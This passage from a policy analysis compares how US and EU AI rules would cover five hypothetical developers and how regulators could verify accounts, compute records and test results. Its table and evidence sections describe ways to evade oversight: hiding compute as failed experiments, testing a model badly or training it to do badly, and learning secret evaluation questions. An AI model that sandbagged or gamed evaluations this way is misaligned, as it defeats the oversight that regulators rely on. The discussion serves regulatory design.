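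| **B** | Must report | Upper tier | Lower tier | Lowest tier | Covered | Depends on a hacking test; voluntary |
| **C** | No duty | Probably no duty | No duty | No duty | Almost certainly not covered | Could qualify; voluntary |
| **D** | Probably must report | Probably no duty | No duty | No duty | Not covered | Almost certainly does not qualify |
| **E** | No duty | Upper tier, unless it wins an exemption | No duty | No duty | Depends on its spending | Unclear for open models; voluntary |

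Developer C has the only model in the group with a known dangerous ability, yet none of the six rules clearly requires C to do anything.

### The laboratory with no revenue

A and B both spend billions on AI, and the $1 billion clause treats them alike. Under SB 53, A must publish and follow a safety framework, but B has only the lower tier's duties because it sells nothing.

The FRONTIER Act would also put B in its lowest tier, but B could leave it quickly. B has already spent more than the $1 billion that the next tier requires, so it would move up at the start of the month after its sales passed $50 million. Under SB 53, B would remain in the lower tier until it had a calendar year with more than $500 million in revenue.

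Until then, neither law would clearly make B test its model for dangerous abilities. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives requires every frontier developer to publish its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new model. But the bill describes these as assessments conducted under the developer's safety framework, which B does not have to write. B could argue that it has no such assessments to publish, as long as it did not knowingly mislead anyone.

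Revenue does not affect how the EU classifies a model, so B would have to run the same tests as A. B would not be exempt for having no sales, because a free download can also place a model on the EU market. If B had released nothing, it could rely on the Act's exclusion for research before release. Revenue does affect the maximum fine. A could owe up to about $600 million, or 3% of its turnover, while B could owe at most €15 million, well under 1% of what it spent on AI last year.

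### The start-up with a hacking model

C's model has used 2.1×10^25 operations in total, about a fifth of the main US threshold. The operations C added cost about $700,000 at the price Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024. The $1 billion clause does not apply either, unless C has very large expenses elsewhere. The model may well fit the 2023 order's definition of a dangerous model if it has the required tens of billions of parameters, but C would still have had no duty to report it.

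The two US texts that use the 10^26 threshold could treat C differently if the open model it started from had taken 2×10^26 operations. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. C has not used that much itself, so it would probably stay outside the law. The FRONTIER Act's definition does not expressly require the developer to have performed the operations itself, and the model's total includes the original training run. C could become a frontier developer after a small amount of fine-tuning, with 72 hours to report incidents and possible fines of $1 million a day. This reading would also cover every small firm that lightly adapted a large open model.

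In the EU, C would be a provider under the one-third rule if it had used more than about 6.7×10^24 operations. It used 15% of that, which would also be well below the fallback limit for systemic-risk models whose original training compute is unknown.

The Commission might still have an argument against C. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the underlying question is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change when the modification passes the one-third limit. Strong new hacking ability looks like a significant change in capabilities, however little computing it took. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, call for case-by-case assessment and leave the authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of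 Justice. But C could reply that it relied on a number the Commission published, and that the Commission chose that number to spare small firms.

Designating the model would not avoid this argument. The European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if nobody has notified the Commission about it, but the testing duties fall on the model's provider, so the Commission would still have to show that C is a provider.

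Hacking ability matters directly only under the June 2026 order. The threshold is classified, so C cannot tell whether its model would cross it and must decide whether asking is worth the trouble. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advise developers to plan for staff with security clearances and a government access period of up to 30 days. They note that the order does not penalize firms for staying out, though those firms may be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts. A could easily meet these demands. For C, a month's delay to its main product could be a serious loss, and a firm that does not sell to the government would gain little in return.

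### The university's biological model

D's model exceeds the 2023 order's biological threshold by a factor of five, so D had to report if a university counts as one of the order's "companies." Commerce's proposed 2024 rule included universities but left biological models to a separate survey, so that question was never settled.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exclude D for two reasons. Its model used 0.5% of the required operations, and its training data, mainly biological sequences, is hard to describe as broad. The $1 billion clause also excludes specialised models of this kind. The June 2026 order concerns hacking, so the ability to design dangerous proteins would not qualify a model.

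The EU text is harder to apply to D. D's model passes the threshold of 10^23 operations for general-purpose models, and some lawyers might argue that protein sequences are a kind of language. But a general-purpose model must also be able to do a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech, which generates text and exceeds the threshold but is not general-purpose because its abilities are narrow. The Commission also raised the threshold after a public consultation, partly because some of its earlier examples were research models from academic groups and non-profits, which it did not consider representative of the models the Act should cover. D therefore has a good case for exemption, but a biological model that also answered questions in English might not.

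### Checking accounts, computing records and test results

To apply these rules, a regulator needs three kinds of evidence, and a developer can falsify or distort all of them.

| | Accounts | Computing records | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where they decide coverage** | The $1 billion clause; the size tests in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act | The 2023 order; the EU presumption; SB 53; the FRONTIER Act | EU designations and exemptions, in part; the June 2026 order |
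| **Who can check them** | Financial auditors | Data centre operators, or inspectors with their records | Testers with access to the model |
| **An easy way to mislead** | Assign research costs to another activity | Describe part of the training as failed experiments | Test the model badly, or train it to do badly |
| **Main difficulty** | Shared costs and planned spending | Showing what the chips were computing | Finding abilities that the testers did not draw out |

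**Accounts.** Companies already keep accounts and pay auditors to check them, so this evidence is the cheapest to collect. But ordinary accounting rules can produce very different totals for the same spending. Suppose a developer buys $900 million of chips that it expects to last six years, and has $700 million of other research costs that year. If it spreads the cost of the chips evenly over the six years, its AI spending for the year is $850 million. If it counts the full price at once, the figure is $1.6 billion. The $1 billion clause uses only the word "spent", so the company could argue for the lower figure. The FRONTIER Act avoids this dispute by counting amounts "paid or incurred", however the company treats them in its accounts.

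A regulator also needs to know which companies are affiliated. Under the FRONTIER Act, a privately held large developer would have to register everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, which could help officials find affiliates whose spending should count. But only large developers would have to register, so a group that hid its connections to stay below the limit would not file the form that might reveal them.

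B would struggle to hide its spending, because it has no paying customers to whom it could assign its chip costs. Any company's planned spending is harder to verify, because a budget is an internal document that the company can replace the day after an inspection.

The Commission's guidelines describe two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran and the speed they achieved. The architecture method usually multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. A regulator that has the figures for both can compare the results.

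Suppose a developer reports a training run of 9×10^25 operations, just below the US threshold. Data centre records show that 40,000 chips ran for 90 days at an average of 4×10^14 operations per second each. That comes to about 1.24×10^26 operations, which is above the threshold. The developer replies that 28% of the work went on abandoned experiments, which brings the total back to about 9×10^25. The records show how much computing the chips did, but not which experiments it went to. To check the developer's claim, an inspector would need the developer's own training logs and someone able to tell whether they were complete.

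Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this kind of dispute to become common. Companies would have an incentive to keep their models just below the threshold, and regulators would respond by auditing training practices, at considerable cost to both sides and without a matching gain in safety. A and B, at five times and twice the threshold, would remain covered despite a 28% dispute. The problem affects only developers near the threshold, but there will always be some developers near a fixed threshold.

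A developer's own tests are easy to distort, so it matters how much access outside testers get. The EU has the most detailed rules on this. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets testers request a model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that runs it. Their access can match that of the provider's own employees. The Commission can also specify how fast the model must run, which prevents a provider from obstructing an evaluation with a very slow connection.

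To prevent falsification, the European Commission can require a provider to switch off logs that would record what the testers did. A provider that could read those logs might learn the questions and train the next version to do well or badly on them. This method depends on the provider switching off every log. The US government addresses the same risk by classifying its benchmark, which depends on keeping the benchmark secret even after testing many companies' models on it.

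The Commission could not inspect every model this closely, so it still needs computing totals, complaints or published benchmark scores to decide where to use these powers.

### Who pays for the checks

Under the FRONTIER Act, A would pay for most of its own supervision. It would hire both its yearly auditor and the licensed organisation that judges its safeguards. It would also pay a registration fee, which the Under Secretary would have to set high enough to cover the cost of running the register. The yearly auditor's findings could not affect its fee, and neither A nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. But A would still choose the auditor, which might hope for another contract next year. As a check on the licensed organisation, the Under Secretary could order an additional assessment to reproduce or validate its findings.

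The Commission can appoint experts for its own evaluations, which removes the developer's influence over who does the work. When judging the experts' independence, it must consider their contracts with any AI provider over at least the past 12 months. This requirement may make experts harder to find, because many of the few qualified people work for developers.

SB 53 leaves most of the cost with the state, since developers do not have to pay for an audit and the Attorney General would have to gather evidence for a lawsuit. This keeps compliance costs low for A and B but makes a false computing total less likely to be discovered.

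For C and D, the burden depends mainly on whether the government does the testing. Commerce's proposed 2023-style survey would have taken a developer hundreds of hours even without new tests. A university group may have nobody whose job is to answer such questions. The government would probably get better answers about models like D's by paying for the evaluation itself.

### Overseas developers of open models

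The quality of the evidence is almost reversed for E. Its accounts and computing records may be in a country that will not share them, but anyone can download its model and test it without E's permission, and E cannot monitor the tests.

Outsiders can also count the parameters in the downloaded file, but they cannot tell from it how much data E used for training. Suppose the model has 300 billion parameters, all of which process every token, and E trained it on 28 trillion tokens. The architecture-based estimate gives about 5×10^25 operations. If E claimed to have used only 5 trillion tokens, the estimate would fall to 9×10^24, just below the EU threshold. Unusually good test results would cast doubt on the claim, but E could attribute them to better training methods.

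Of the six rules, the EU Act applies most clearly to E. It covers firms established outside the EU that place models on the EU market, and open-source providers lose their exemptions once a model has systemic risk. E would therefore have to appoint a representative in the EU before releasing the model there, under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. E could seek an exemption by arguing that it used only about a sixth of the computing in a frontier run, but the argument would fail if its model performed as well as the leading models.

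The Act gives the Commission a chance to intervene before the weights are public, because E has to notify it once E knows that the model will pass the threshold. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a violation, even before it opens formal proceedings. This power is much less useful once E has published the weights. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, lists withdrawal and recall as possible measures, but neither removes the copies on other people's computers. A fine is also hard to collect from a company with no money or customers in the EU.

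European businesses that build on E's model could help the Commission by reporting E if they think it has broken the rules. Since July 2026, they have been able to do this through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A business is likely to complain if E withholds documents it needs. It has less reason to report that a free and useful model is too dangerous, because it could then lose the model.

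E has no duties under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act because its model is below 10^26 operations. If its next model took 2×10^26, the federal bill would appear to cover it even without a US office, since the definition includes entities operating in "foreign commerce". E would then have to publish a report and disclose incidents. If it refused, fines could build up at $1 million a day, but the government could collect them only by finding assets in the United States or persuading a foreign court to help. Even under an emergency order, a US cloud company that had independently downloaded the model could normally keep offering it.

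The $1 billion clause has no nationality requirement either, but applying it would depend on accounts that US officials may be unable to inspect. It also refers to a single "individual or entity", so if a large foreign group developed the model through a small subsidiary, regulators would have to prove the connection using the group's records.

The Republican chairs of two House committees proposed restricting customers' use of Chinese open-weight models instead. Their report, described in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), found that American start-ups and large companies are adopting these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. It names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.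 They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

A ban of this kind is much easier to enforce than a duty on E, because federal contractors are within reach of US law and want to keep their contracts. A contractor would still need to know which models its suppliers use. If C had built its product on a Chinese model and renamed the model, C's customers might not know where it came from. The government could require suppliers to disclose the original model, and could compare its weights with those of the supplier's model if it doubted the disclosure.

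The ban would also address a different danger from the one that testing rules are meant to find. It could protect agencies from hidden flaws in a foreign model, or from depending on a supplier that a rival government controls. It would not stop a criminal from downloading the same model and using it to attack a hospital. It would exclude a harmless Chinese translation model while permitting an American open model with strong hacking ability.

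The defensive measures in the June 2026 order may be its most useful part in the case of the hospital attack. The text in the Federal Register does not limit government benchmarking to American or closed models, so the NSA could test E's weights as soon as they were public, without E having to volunteer. However, people briefed on the later framework said that the framework covers only closed models. Another section of the order sets up a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs, and directs officials to make defensive tools available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. If the NSA learned from its tests which kinds of flaw E's model was good at finding, the clearinghouse could have those repaired first.
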